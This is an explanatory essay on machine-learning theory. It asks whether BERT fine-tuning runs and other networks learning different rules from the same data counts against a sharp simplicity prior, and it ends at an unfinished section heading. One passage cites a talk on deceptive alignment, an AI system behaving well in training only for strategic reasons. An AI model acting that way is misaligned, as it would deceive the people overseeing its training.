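# Seed-to-seed variation in learned rules as evidence against a sharp simplicity prior

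## Random seeds, ambiguous data and the preference for simple rules

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from some initial weights and changes them in small steps until the network's answers on a set of examples are close to correct. Several parts of this process are random, and a number called the random seed determines the random choices in each run. Two networks trained with the same data and design but different seeds usually score about the same on ordinary tests. On unfamiliar inputs, their answers sometimes differ widely and systematically, as though each network had learned a different rule from the same examples.

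Training runs with different seeds often end with different rules. Some researchers treat this as evidence against the popular explanation that neural networks work well because training strongly favours the simplest rule that fits the data. They argue that if it did, the runs ought to end with the same rule.

### What a seed fixes

When a network is trained from scratch, every weight starts at a random value. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained more than 3,500 small networks on grammar tasks. Each network's seed determined both its initial weights and the order in which it received the examples. The order matters because each training step builds on the steps before it. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on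 the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated these three sources of randomness by training 100 networks at a time, varying one source and holding the other two fixed. Changing the initial weights often produced more disagreement among the networks on individual inputs than changing the order or the dropout.

Fine-tuning leaves less to chance, because it starts from a pretrained network, one already trained on a large body of general data, and trains it further on a narrower task. All the runs start from the same pretrained weights. The seed sets only the order of the new examples, the initial weights of a small final layer that turns the network's output into an answer for the task, and the dropout, if there is any. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The final layer held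 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, or about 0.0006%, and only these started at random values. Dodge and colleagues paired every initialization seed with every ordering seed and found that the two contributed about equally to the spread in scores.

Two fine-tuning runs start with almost the same weights, while two runs from scratch start with very different ones. Repeating either kind of run costs money, which limits the evidence for large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases in language models, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because of this cost, and itself uses three.

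### Data that fit two rules

The standard example comes from English grammar. To turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, a speaker moves an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. But which auxiliary, if the sentence has two? Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, illustrate two candidate rules with sentences about a unicorn:

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main auxiliary |
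|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

In the upper sentence, the first auxiliary belongs to the main verb, so both rules give the same question. In the lower sentence, the first auxiliary is inside a clause that describes the unicorn, so the rules give different questions. Only "move the main auxiliary" gives a grammatical English question.

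If a training set contains only questions of the upper kind, the data are ambiguous because both rules fit them perfectly. More examples of that kind would not help decide between the rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear the sentences that would distinguish the two rules, yet all of them learn to move the main auxiliary, so they must have an innate preference for rules based on sentence structure over rules based on word order. Researchers have since given the same task to neural networks, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also uses it.

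An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data. If the training data are ambiguous, so is this test, and a network can score 100% with either rule. An out-of-distribution test draws on a different source, which researchers can choose so that the rules give different answers. On sentences like the lower one, a network that always moves the main auxiliary scores 100%, and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0%. A score in between means the network applies neither rule consistently.

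"Rule" here means a systematic way of getting from inputs to outputs. Researchers identify a network's rule from its out-of-distribution answers, without having to find a written instruction inside the network. A heuristic is a rule that relies on a surface cue and fails where the cue no longer predicts the correct answer. "Move the first auxiliary" is one example. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) gives another from image classification: if water in the background usually accompanies one label in the training photographs, a network can do well by detecting water, but this fails on photographs where the background and the label no longer go together.

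### Inductive bias and simplicity

When the data fit more than one rule, whatever leads a learner to one rule over another is its inductive bias. McCoy, Frank and Linzen give the example of someone pointing at a blue triangle and calling it a "blick". One learner concludes that "blick" means triangle, and another that it means blue thing.

A count in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) shows why every network needs an inductive bias to generalize. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs with a yes-or-no output has 128 possible inputs. If a network is trained on 64 of them, there are 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, ways to fill in the other 64 answers, and all of them fit the training data. A learner that picked among these at random would do no better than chance on the unseen inputs. Networks do much better than that when the function has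 a simple pattern, so they have some inductive bias. The dispute is over what kind of bias it is and how strong.

Simplicity is the leading candidate. Researchers usually define it as low Kolmogorov complexity, where an object's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. To apply the measure to a function, one can write out its answers to all possible inputs as a single string. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and no procedure can compute it exactly for every object, so researchers use stand-ins. Mingard and colleagues measured how well a standard compression method shortens the string.

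A prior is the set of probabilities a learner assigns before it receives any data. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on a prior in which a program's probability "decays exponentially in its length" (*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2026). A simplicity prior is any prior that gives simpler functions more probability. A neural network also has a natural prior, which is the probability that it computes each function when its weights are set at random, before any training.

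Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe a recurring view in recent work that the usual ways of building and training networks give a distribution over functions that is "sharply skewed toward simple" ones. Researchers dispute how much of this skew comes from the network's design and how much from the training procedure. Nearly all possible functions are enormously complex, so a prior can favour simple functions over them while giving two short rules nearly the same probability. A *sharp* simplicity prior, as the term is used here, must meet a stronger condition by giving nearly all the probability to the single simplest rule that fits the data.

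A sharp simplicity prior also does not guarantee the right answer, because "move the first auxiliary" may well be the simpler of the two grammar rules. If it is, the prediction to test is that a sharp prior would make every network get the second unicorn question wrong.

### Underspecification

Much of the interest in repeated runs came from a practical worry. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. These predictors can behave very differently in use, and engineers can't tell them apart with the usual test.

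D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.5 with five infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with ten. Settings with the same growth rate fit the early data equally well but can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The setting that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of D, much as the rule a network learns may depend on its seed.

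Underspecification differs from a more familiar kind of failure, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and one network that learned to diagnose lesions came to rely heavily on the ink. This misleading cue improves the score on the training source, so one would expect every run to pick it up. With underspecification, runs score alike on the ordinary test but then fail in different ways, or only some of them fail.

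The researchers retrained the same model with new seeds (50 times, for one image classifier) and gave the results "stress tests", each of which probes an aspect of behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. They measured how much the stress-test scores varied and checked whether they followed small differences in the ordinary score, which would mean the runs were never equal. They also looked for systematic differences between the runs, since scattered errors would be much less interesting. A handful of seeds explores only a small part of what a pipeline could produce, so the method tends to understate how much the models can vary.

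Statisticians use an older, related term, the Rashomon effect, for the existence of many different models that describe the same data about equally well. The number of such models is a poor guide to how much they disagree. In experiments by Apicella and colleagues, larger sets of near-equal networks did not necessarily disagree more. Ambiguity is a property of the data, whereas underspecification also depends on the training, and a sharp simplicity prior would remove underspecification even where the data remained ambiguous.

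### The argument in three steps

McCoy, Min and Linzen made an early version of the inference in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT 100 times and found that the runs had nearly equal ordinary scores but very unequal scores on a test of syntax. They suggested that training favoured many available solutions equally, and that models with stronger inductive biases would vary less. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, tied the result to simplicity in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk on whether an AI system might behave well in training only for strategic reasons. Hubinger described two pictures of training. In the first, training finds the simplest model that fits, and all runs converge on essentially the same behaviour. In the second, called path dependence, the outcome depends on the particular route a run takes. Hubinger cited the BERT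 runs as evidence for path dependence, while leaning slightly towards the first picture overall.

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. If training had a sharp simplicity prior, runs on the same data with different seeds would nearly all end with the same rule, the simplest one that fits.
2. Runs on the same data with different seeds do not nearly all end with the same rule.
3. So training does not have a sharp simplicity prior.

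The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so a critic has to reject one of them. Even if the conclusion is correct, there could still be a milder preference for simple rules.

Most of the experiments bear on step 2. Repeated fine-tuning tests it on ordinary language data, with the pretrained weights held constant. Training from scratch on ambiguous data tests it where the experimenter knows that both rules fit, and repeated runs of larger language models test whether it still holds as networks grow. Researchers who reverse-engineer circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation, test it inside the network, where two runs might reach the same answers by different methods. The use of diversification methods, which push several networks to fit the same data in different ways, bears on step 2 from the opposite direction. It suggests that ordinary runs tend to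 agree, since there would otherwise be little reason to push them. Agreement is harder to establish than variation. As Robert Kirk noted in a comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post that lists variation across seeds among its open questions, showing that two networks are equivalent would require comparing them on basically all inputs.

Step 1 needs different evidence. It assumes that one of the competing rules is clearly simpler than the other, which researchers can check in the cases people cite by comparing the rules' complexity. It also assumes that training returns functions roughly in line with the prior. Direct measurements of the prior can test that assumption, and can also test the conclusion in step 3 without repeated runs.

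## What a simplicity prior predicts about repeated runs

A simplicity prior can favour simple functions slightly or overwhelmingly, and the amount of agreement to expect between runs depends on which it is. Theorists often write the preference as

P(f) ∝ 2^(−aK(f)).

K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function f, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The slope a sets how fast a function's probability falls as its complexity rises. Each extra bit halves the probability when a = 1 and divides it by four when a = 2. When a = 0, all functions are equally probable.

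The slope of 1 has a natural interpretation in terms of the prior over programs that Solomonoff (1964) introduced in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) explains the idea with a monkey typing zeros and ones at random on a computer. The monkey has one chance in two of getting each bit of a given program right, so it types a particular 20-bit program with probability 2^−20, about one in a million, and a particular 21-bit program half as often.

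### The odds between two rules

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, writes the odds between two theories as a product of two ratios. One is the ratio of their prior probabilities, and the other compares how well they predicted the data. When the training data are ambiguous, both rules predict every training answer correctly, so the ratio for the data is 1 and the odds stay where the prior put them. If A is the simpler rule and B the more complex one,

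P(A | data) / P(B | data) = 2^(−aK(A)) / 2^(−aK(B)) = 2^(a × (K(B) − K(A))).

The difference K(B) − K(A) is the complexity gap.

MacKay compares two rules that fit the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One is "add 4", and the other is a cubic formula, −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, which computes each number from the previous one, x. If the first number and the added integer could each be anything from −50 to 50, the probability of picking the right pair is 1 in 101², or about 13.3 bits. The cubic rule needs a first number and three exact fractions, and under similar assumptions its probability is about 2.5 × 10^−12, or 38.5 bits. The gap of about 25 bits makes the odds in favour of "add 4" about forty million to one. MacKay gave the two families of rule equal prior probability, so this preference did not have to be built in. It arises because the cubic rule has more numbers to set, and most settings produce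 some other sequence.

Suppose each training run independently ends with one of two rules, with probabilities set by these odds. At a slope of 1, a gap of 10 bits gives odds of 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favor of the simpler rule. The chance that 100 runs all end with the simpler rule is then (1,024/1,025)^100, or about 91%. With a gap of 1 bit, the odds are 2 to 1, so about a third of the runs should end with the more complex rule.

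| Complexity gap at slope 1 | Odds for the simpler rule | Expected runs in 100 with the more complex rule | Chance that all 100 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 to 1 | 50 | practically zero |
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 33 | practically zero |
| 3 bits | 8 to 1 | 11 | about 1 in 130,000 |
| 5 bits | 32 to 1 | 3 | 5% |
| 7 bits | 128 to 1 | 0.8 | 46% |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1 | 91% |

These differences are small, since a single character of ordinary program text takes eight bits. At a slope of 1, a rule one character shorter than its rival should have about a two-in-three chance of being learned in all 100 runs.

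### Working backwards from the runs

Researchers have the runs and want to learn about the prior, so they need the formula in reverse. If k runs out of n end with the simpler rule, the best estimate is

slope × gap = log₂(k / (n − k)).

If 80 of 100 runs learn the simpler rule, the odds are 4 to 1 and the product is 2, with a 95% range of about 1.3 to 2.8. An even split gives a product of zero, with a range of about 0.6 on either side. A clear majority for the more complex rule gives a negative product, which means either that the prior does not favour simplicity or that the researcher has misjudged which rule is simpler.

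When every run ends with the simpler rule, the runs give only a lower limit on the odds favoring that rule. If each run had a 94.2% chance of ending with it, 50 runs would all do so 5% of the time. Fifty such runs out of 50 therefore imply, at 95% confidence, odds of at least about 16 to 1, or a product of at least about 4. Each doubling of the number of runs raises the limit on the product by only about one bit, so showing a product of 10 would take about 3,070 runs with no exceptions. Small samples show almost nothing, because three runs agree one time in four even when the two rules are equally likely.

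Seed counts also cannot separate the slope from the gap. A two-to-one split fits a slope of 1 with a gap of 1 bit as well as it fits a slope of 0.01 with a gap of 100 bits, although the first prior is a hundred times steeper. To find the slope, researchers have to estimate the gap another way. Better still, they could repeat the experiment on several tasks with different gaps and check whether the log odds rise in proportion to the gap.

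A defender of the argument from seeds could reasonably reply that if two grammar rules each take something like 100 bits to write down, their lengths would match to within a bit only by coincidence. Even splits should therefore be rare at a slope of 1, and if they turned up on task after task, a shallow slope would explain them better than repeated coincidence. I expect selection to weaken this reply, because people who study variation between runs tend to pick tasks on which runs vary, and these may be the tasks where the rules happen to be close in length.

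### Steep priors that still spread

Real data sets usually leave many more than two candidates, most of them complex. Bédard notes that there are fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. Each extra bit doubles the number of programs, and the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K.

At a slope of 1, about 2^K functions have complexity K and each has a weight of 2^−K, so their total weight is about 1 whatever K is. The prior therefore spreads its probability roughly evenly over the levels of complexity. The shares cannot stay exactly equal if complexity has no upper limit, because infinitely many equal shares add up to infinity. Solomonoff's original sum over programs had this problem, as Bédard explains. The standard fix is to require that no valid program be the beginning of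 another, which leaves few enough long programs to keep the total at or below 1. A network with a fixed, finite set of inputs has a finite number of levels, so the problem does not arise.

Suppose one 20-bit function fits the training data, and so do 1,024 variants of 30 bits each. At a slope of 1, the 20-bit function is 1,024 times as probable as any one variant, so the variants together are as probable as it is. Half the runs should end with the simplest function and the other half with one of the variants. Two runs would end with exactly the same function only about a quarter of the time.

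| Slope | One 20-bit function against one 30-bit function | All 30-bit functions against all 20-bit functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | equally probable | 1,024 times as probable |
| 0.5 | 32 times as probable | 32 times as probable |
| 1 | 1,024 times as probable | equally probable |
| 2 | about a million times as probable | 1/1,024 as probable |

A "strong" simplicity prior can mean a steep one, in which a simple function is far more probable than a complex one, or a concentrated one, in which a single rule has nearly all the probability. A prior can be steep without being concentrated. Mingard and colleagues built a network in which the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but random weights still gave complex functions most of the time. With ordinary settings, their network's prior had a slope close to 1. When they trained it 1,000 times from different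 initial weights on half the inputs of a small function, it still learned many different functions.

Training data rule out many of the competing functions. Each yes-or-no example eliminates about half of the functions unrelated to the true pattern, so 100 examples leave about one in 2^100 of them. But no number of ambiguous examples will eliminate a function that follows the simple rule on inputs like those in training and departs from it elsewhere. The same prior can therefore produce a posterior that is concentrated for one data set and spread out for another.

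Variants also complicate the comparison of two rules. Many slightly different functions can count as "move the main auxiliary", so the odds between two rules depend on the total weight of the functions that count as each. If both rules have about the same number of variants at each extra length, the effect of the variants cancels and the formula for the odds still holds. If they don't, a rule with one 20-bit version can have the same total weight as a rule with 1,024 versions of 30 bits. Runs would then split evenly between the two rules even though their simplest versions differ by 10 bits.

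### Sampling or searching

All these calculations treat a training run as a random draw from the prior, restricted to the functions that fit the data. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) makes a similar informal assumption, that stochastic gradient descent "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". Stochastic gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, and the zero-error region contains every setting of the weights that fits the training data. If one function occupies a thousand times as much of this region as another, training should find it a thousand times as often.

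Training might instead search for the single most probable function. If the search always succeeded, every run would end with the simpler rule, whether the gap was 1 bit or 1,000 and however shallow the prior's slope. Agreement between runs would then not show how strong the prior was, while disagreement would count against even a weak preference for simplicity, unless the rules were exactly tied. The theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* links small weights to simple functions, but only for a search that reaches the global optimum. A search that sometimes gets stuck short of the optimum could return different rules from different starting points, even if it was always searching for the simplest one.

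MacKay points out that ideal Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their probabilities, rather than choosing one theory. If the odds favor the simpler of two rules by 2 to 1, an averaging learner would give that rule's answer a probability of two-thirds in every run, on every question where the rules disagree. A researcher who recorded only each run's preferred answers would find that all the runs agreed. If each run instead sampled one rule, the same prior would produce a two-to-one split between runs.

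With a sharp prior, runs end up agreeing whether training works by sampling or by successful searching or averaging. A split between runs therefore counts against the combination of a sharp prior and training that follows it, though a defender of the sharp prior can still blame the training. Whether training samples or searches matters more for milder priors, because sampling from a mild prior would produce a split.

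### Complexity in terms that suit the network

The formula also needs a measure of complexity, and program length depends on the programming language. By the invariance theorem, which Bédard proves, switching languages changes an object's complexity by at most a constant, because a program from one language can run in another with an interpreter added in front of it. The constant hardly matters for very long programs, but it can easily exceed 10 bits, and the gap in complexity between two short rules can shift by up to twice the constant. That is enough to turn an expected even split into near-certain agreement or to reverse which rule counts as simpler.

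Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that any prior is a simplicity prior in a language that gives short codes to whatever the prior makes probable. They illustrate this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The functions x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both leave 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, but at 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. The first looks much simpler, and it belongs to a small family of 361 straight-line functions. Yet the cubic belongs to an equally small family, the functions that begin x³ − 4x², so counting alone gives no reason to start with the straight lines.

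If researchers could choose the description language after seeing the runs, they could make a simplicity prior fit any split of runs between rules. A fair test needs a simplicity measure that is fixed beforehand and reflects what the network's architecture makes easy to represent.

Even with a suitable measure, the formula is an idealization. The result that Valle Pérez and colleagues apply to networks is an upper limit, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where a and b depend on how the network's weights determine its function. The limit makes complex functions improbable without guaranteeing that simple ones are probable. For example, Mingard and colleagues describe a very simple function, whose 32 answers are the pattern 1001 repeated eight times, that never appeared in 10^8 random settings of the weights. Theory suggests that most random draws produce functions near the limit on a logarithmic scale.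 But Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities in their small network span 39 powers of ten, and a factor of 1,000 is a small error on that scale. An error of that size could still turn an even split between two competing rules into odds of 1,000 to 1.

### Finished runs and pretrained weights

The odds formula leaves out the data, but even a small difference in fit can outweigh the prior. If one rule gave each correct training answer a probability 1% higher than its rival did, then over 1,000 examples the data would favour it by about 21,000 to 1. That is more than 14 bits, enough to outweigh a 10-bit gap at a slope of 1. The comparison therefore needs runs that have finished learning the training data, and data that are ambiguous between the rules.

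It is not obvious when a run has finished, because training can change a network's function even after the network answers every training example correctly. Mingard and colleagues recorded each function when the network first reached that point. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, sometimes makes a network generalize long after it has memorized its training data, a phenomenon called grokking. If researchers stop all their runs at the same step, some of the variation they see may come from networks that would later have converged on the same rule.

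Fine-tuning needs a different measure of complexity because the pretrained network already contains a great deal of information. That measure is conditional complexity, K(f | w), the length of the shortest program that computes f given the pretrained weights w as input. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*. To reproduce the play, someone starting from nothing needs the whole text, perhaps compressed, while someone with an internet connection needs only a short command to download it, and someone who has memorized it needs only the title.

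In the same way, a pretrained language model may already contain most of what two competing rules require. Suppose one rule takes 100 bits from scratch and the other 130, but given the pretrained weights they take only 5 and 6. At a slope of 1, the odds in favor of the shorter rule fall from about a billion to one to 2 to 1. Pretraining could also reverse the order, if the rule that is longer from scratch was more useful during pretraining. Many fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model therefore measure only the difference in length between the rules given that model's weights, and this difference could change with another pretrained model.

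## One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

The BERT study that Hubinger cited as evidence for path dependence dates from November 2019, and McCoy and colleagues published it at a workshop in 2020. Other researchers had already trained many copies of small networks and found that the copies generalized differently, but they had used artificial tasks and deliberately withheld certain kinds of example. McCoy and colleagues asked whether runs would still vary when trained on a large collection of ordinary English that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

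Every fine-tuning run started from the same pretrained copy of the smaller of BERT's two standard versions, which has 12 layers and about 110 million weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial values of the final layer's weights, of which there were about 2,300. Each run went through the training data three times.

### Entailment and three shortcuts

The training data came from MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. A model classifies each pair by whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". Someone who lives in Carrollton may or may not have a house there, so that pair of statements is neutral.

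A model can do well on MNLI by checking how much the two sentences overlap, without working out who did what to whom. HANS, a test set that McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019, targets three heuristics of this kind.

| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis... | A pair on which this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. |
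| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

HANS has two categories of sentence pairs for each heuristic, one where the heuristic gives the right answer and one where it gives the wrong answer. Each of the six categories has five sentence patterns, and there are 30,000 pairs in all. A model that always followed the heuristics would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second. HANS has only two labels, so McCoy and colleagues counted predictions of both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "not entailed".

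At least one pair in MNLI's development set distinguishes these heuristics from a correct reading of English. In it, a character leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. The words overlap almost completely, but the right answer is "contradiction", and all 100 runs got it wrong. If the training set has a few such pairs too, a model that understood word order would fit it slightly better than one that relied on overlap.

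### Where the runs agreed and where they split

On 9,815 new MNLI sentence pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the sentence pairs, whereas two models with these scores and unrelated errors would agree on only about 72%. All 100 runs were right on the same 6,526 sentence pairs and wrong on another 526.

On HANS, every run scored at least 93% in each category where the heuristics give the right answer, but the runs differed where the heuristics fail.

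| Pairs that are not entailed | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap, all patterns** | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| **Subsequence, all patterns** | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| **Constituent, all patterns** | 3% | 24% | 13% |

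The range in the paper's abstract, 0.0% to 66.2%, is for swapped subjects and objects. This was the most variable of the six categories, and the other five were fairly consistent. Even within this category, results for passives were almost identical across runs. The models nearly always classified "The student was stopped by the doctor" as implying "The student stopped the doctor". If 100 runs out of 100 follow one rule, the odds in favour of that rule are at least about 33 to 1, at 95% confidence. So for passives the experiment is evidence of a strong shared preference for a wrong rule.

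The category averages also hide some variation. On constituent pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not imply that the senators ran, scores ranged from 14% to 70%.

The runs differed systematically, but by degrees, rather than dividing cleanly into heuristic followers and competent readers. Most leaned towards the heuristic, and even the best run scored only 55% on the lexical-overlap category as a whole, where guessing would score 50%. The mean was 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With the same mean, the standard deviation would have been 45 points if each run had scored either 0% or 100%, and under one point if every run had guessed "not entailed" at random on 28% of the pairs.

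### Real differences and lucky test sets

Runs can get different test scores without differing in quality. Jordan (2023) tested for this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* by training a small image classifier 60,000 times. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the highest was 1.4 points above the lowest. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all the variation came from which images happened to be in the test set.

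To estimate how much real variation remains, Jordan subtracts what unrelated errors would produce. For a large test set of n examples, the formula is approximately

real variance = Var(score) − (1/n²) × Σ Var(correctness on example i).

All variances are across runs. The two terms cancel if each run's errors on different examples are unrelated, but the first term is larger if runs tend to get whole groups of examples right or wrong together. For the image classifier, the formula gives a real standard deviation of 0.033 points.

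Jordan fine-tuned both versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. After the correction, the smaller version's standard deviation fell from 0.80 points to 0.21, but the larger version's fell only from 2.24 to 2.08. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, real variation rose from 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs to 0.257 on sketches, which came from a different source. Jordan reports no explanation for this increase.

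Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) had already split the variance on HANS in the same way in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*. They trained several language models ten times each and tested them on twelve specialized sets. BERT's overall HANS score had a standard deviation of 1.51 points, but errors unrelated to one another could explain only 0.10 points. On MNLI the standard deviation was 0.24 points, and unrelated errors could explain 0.18. Jordan's formula gives a real standard deviation of about 0.16 points on MNLI and 1.5 on HANS, so the variation on HANS is not test-set noise.

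Zhou and colleagues traced the variation between seeds to the way researchers build tests like HANS. HANS fills templates with different nouns and verbs, and a model tends to get all the pairs from one template right or wrong together. Scores varied much less on tests from natural sources. On one set of arithmetic questions, the standard deviation of BERT's scores was 0.66 points for the natural part and 3.47 for the synthetic part.

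A thousand near-copies of one question make a benchmark less reliable, because a single change in the model can move the score by many points. Such swings are to be expected if models learn rules, since a rule answers all the near-copies in the same way. But the rules that differ between runs need not be the ones HANS was meant to detect. In the most strongly linked pair of examples that Zhou and colleagues found, one premise began "Though the author encouraged the lawyer", and in the other the lawyer "thought that the senators supported the manager". The first premise implies that the author encouraged the lawyer, but the second does not imply that the senators supported the manager. A run that followed the constituent heuristic would get the first right and the second wrong. In practice, runs tended to get both right or both wrong, so the runs must differ in some other way.

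Accuracy can also exaggerate a small difference between runs. A run that gives "entailment" a probability of 51% on every swapped pair scores 0% on them, while one that gives "entailment" 49% and "neutral" 51% scores 100%. The published accuracies don't show how many of the 100 runs were close to such a threshold.

When training stops might also matter. Zhou and colleagues found that HANS scores rose and fell during training while MNLI scores stayed smooth. They then used 80% of the HANS pairs to choose each run's best checkpoint and tested it on the rest. The mean score rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points. Unlucky stopping times therefore explain little of the variation between seeds.

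### The authors' explanation

A network's loss measures how far its answers are from the correct ones, and a local minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change can reduce the loss. McCoy and colleagues describe neural networks as low-bias learners and suggest that fine-tuning has many local minima that are "equally attractive" to BERT. If so, which minimum BERT reaches is essentially arbitrary and can easily change with the initial weights and the order of the examples. They contrast BERT with children, who hear very different sentences and still end up with similar grammars.

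The word "equally" overstates the results. If the minima were equally attractive, it would be strange for 100 runs to treat passives in the same wrong way, or for hardly any run to score above chance on the lexical-overlap category. The results fit better with several minima that are not equally attractive, most of which involve some reliance on overlap.

McCoy and colleagues proposed using models with stronger inductive biases, which would help training choose among the minima, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence, so that fewer minima can ignore syntax. Researchers have tried the second remedy, which changes the evidence but not the prior. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) lists an earlier experiment in which extra training pairs about syntax raised BERT's average HANS score from 57% to 65%, with no change on MNLI.

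Runs can score higher on average without agreeing more. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that finds misleading cues in a data set and trains the model to rely on them less. On the lexical-overlap pairs that are not entailed, BERT scored 9.5% ± 9.8 with ordinary training and 54.3% ± 18.9 over three seeds with the new method. Three seeds give only a rough idea of the spread, but they show no sign that runs converge once the model depends less on overlap.

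### Two basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the minima directly, using the same 100 fine-tuned models. A model is a list of weights, so one can mix two models A and B by averaging their lists:

weights of the mixture = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B).

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from B to A. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at intervals of one-tenth along this line, using 512 MNLI pairs. The two models are in the same basin if the loss stays low all the way, and a barrier separates them if it rises in the middle.

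Barrier height is usually measured as how far the loss rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends of the path. This measure misses humps that stay below the line. If the losses along the path are 1.0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0, the barrier height is zero, even though the loss rises by 0.4 between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the largest barrier on any part of the path, which they call the convexity gap and which is 0.4 in this example.

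They computed the gap for every pair of models and grouped the models with small gaps between them. The 100 runs fell into two clusters, one of 88 and one of 12. On the lexical-overlap pairs that are not entailed, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%.

Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster syntax-aware. Its members tend to rely on the constituent heuristic, which requires some ability to divide a sentence into units. The other 12 models behave more like a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. These 12 do better on constituent pairs, but Juneja and colleagues think this is because the models failed to learn the syntax that the constituent heuristic needs. So the two clusters rely on different heuristics, and neither has learned the correct rule.

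The difference between the two clusters explains about 30% of the variance in lexical-overlap scores, a figure calculated from their sizes, means and standard deviations. The other 70% is variation within clusters, nearly all of it among the 88 syntax-aware runs, so two rules would be too simple a description of what the 100 runs learned.

Juneja and colleagues used 100 further runs to check whether more training would bring the smaller cluster over to the larger one. These runs were on QQP, a data set of paired questions in which the task is to spot duplicates, and they also formed two clusters. As fine-tuning went on, some runs near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but runs near the middle of either cluster moved further in. The basins seem to trap these runs. The test covered only the standard three passes through the data, so it can't exclude a much later move.

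The barriers also exist only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues easily joined the two basins with curved paths along which the loss stayed nearly constant. A region of good solutions connects the basins, though ordinary fine-tuning does not seem to move through it.

### Did the two clusters fit equally well?

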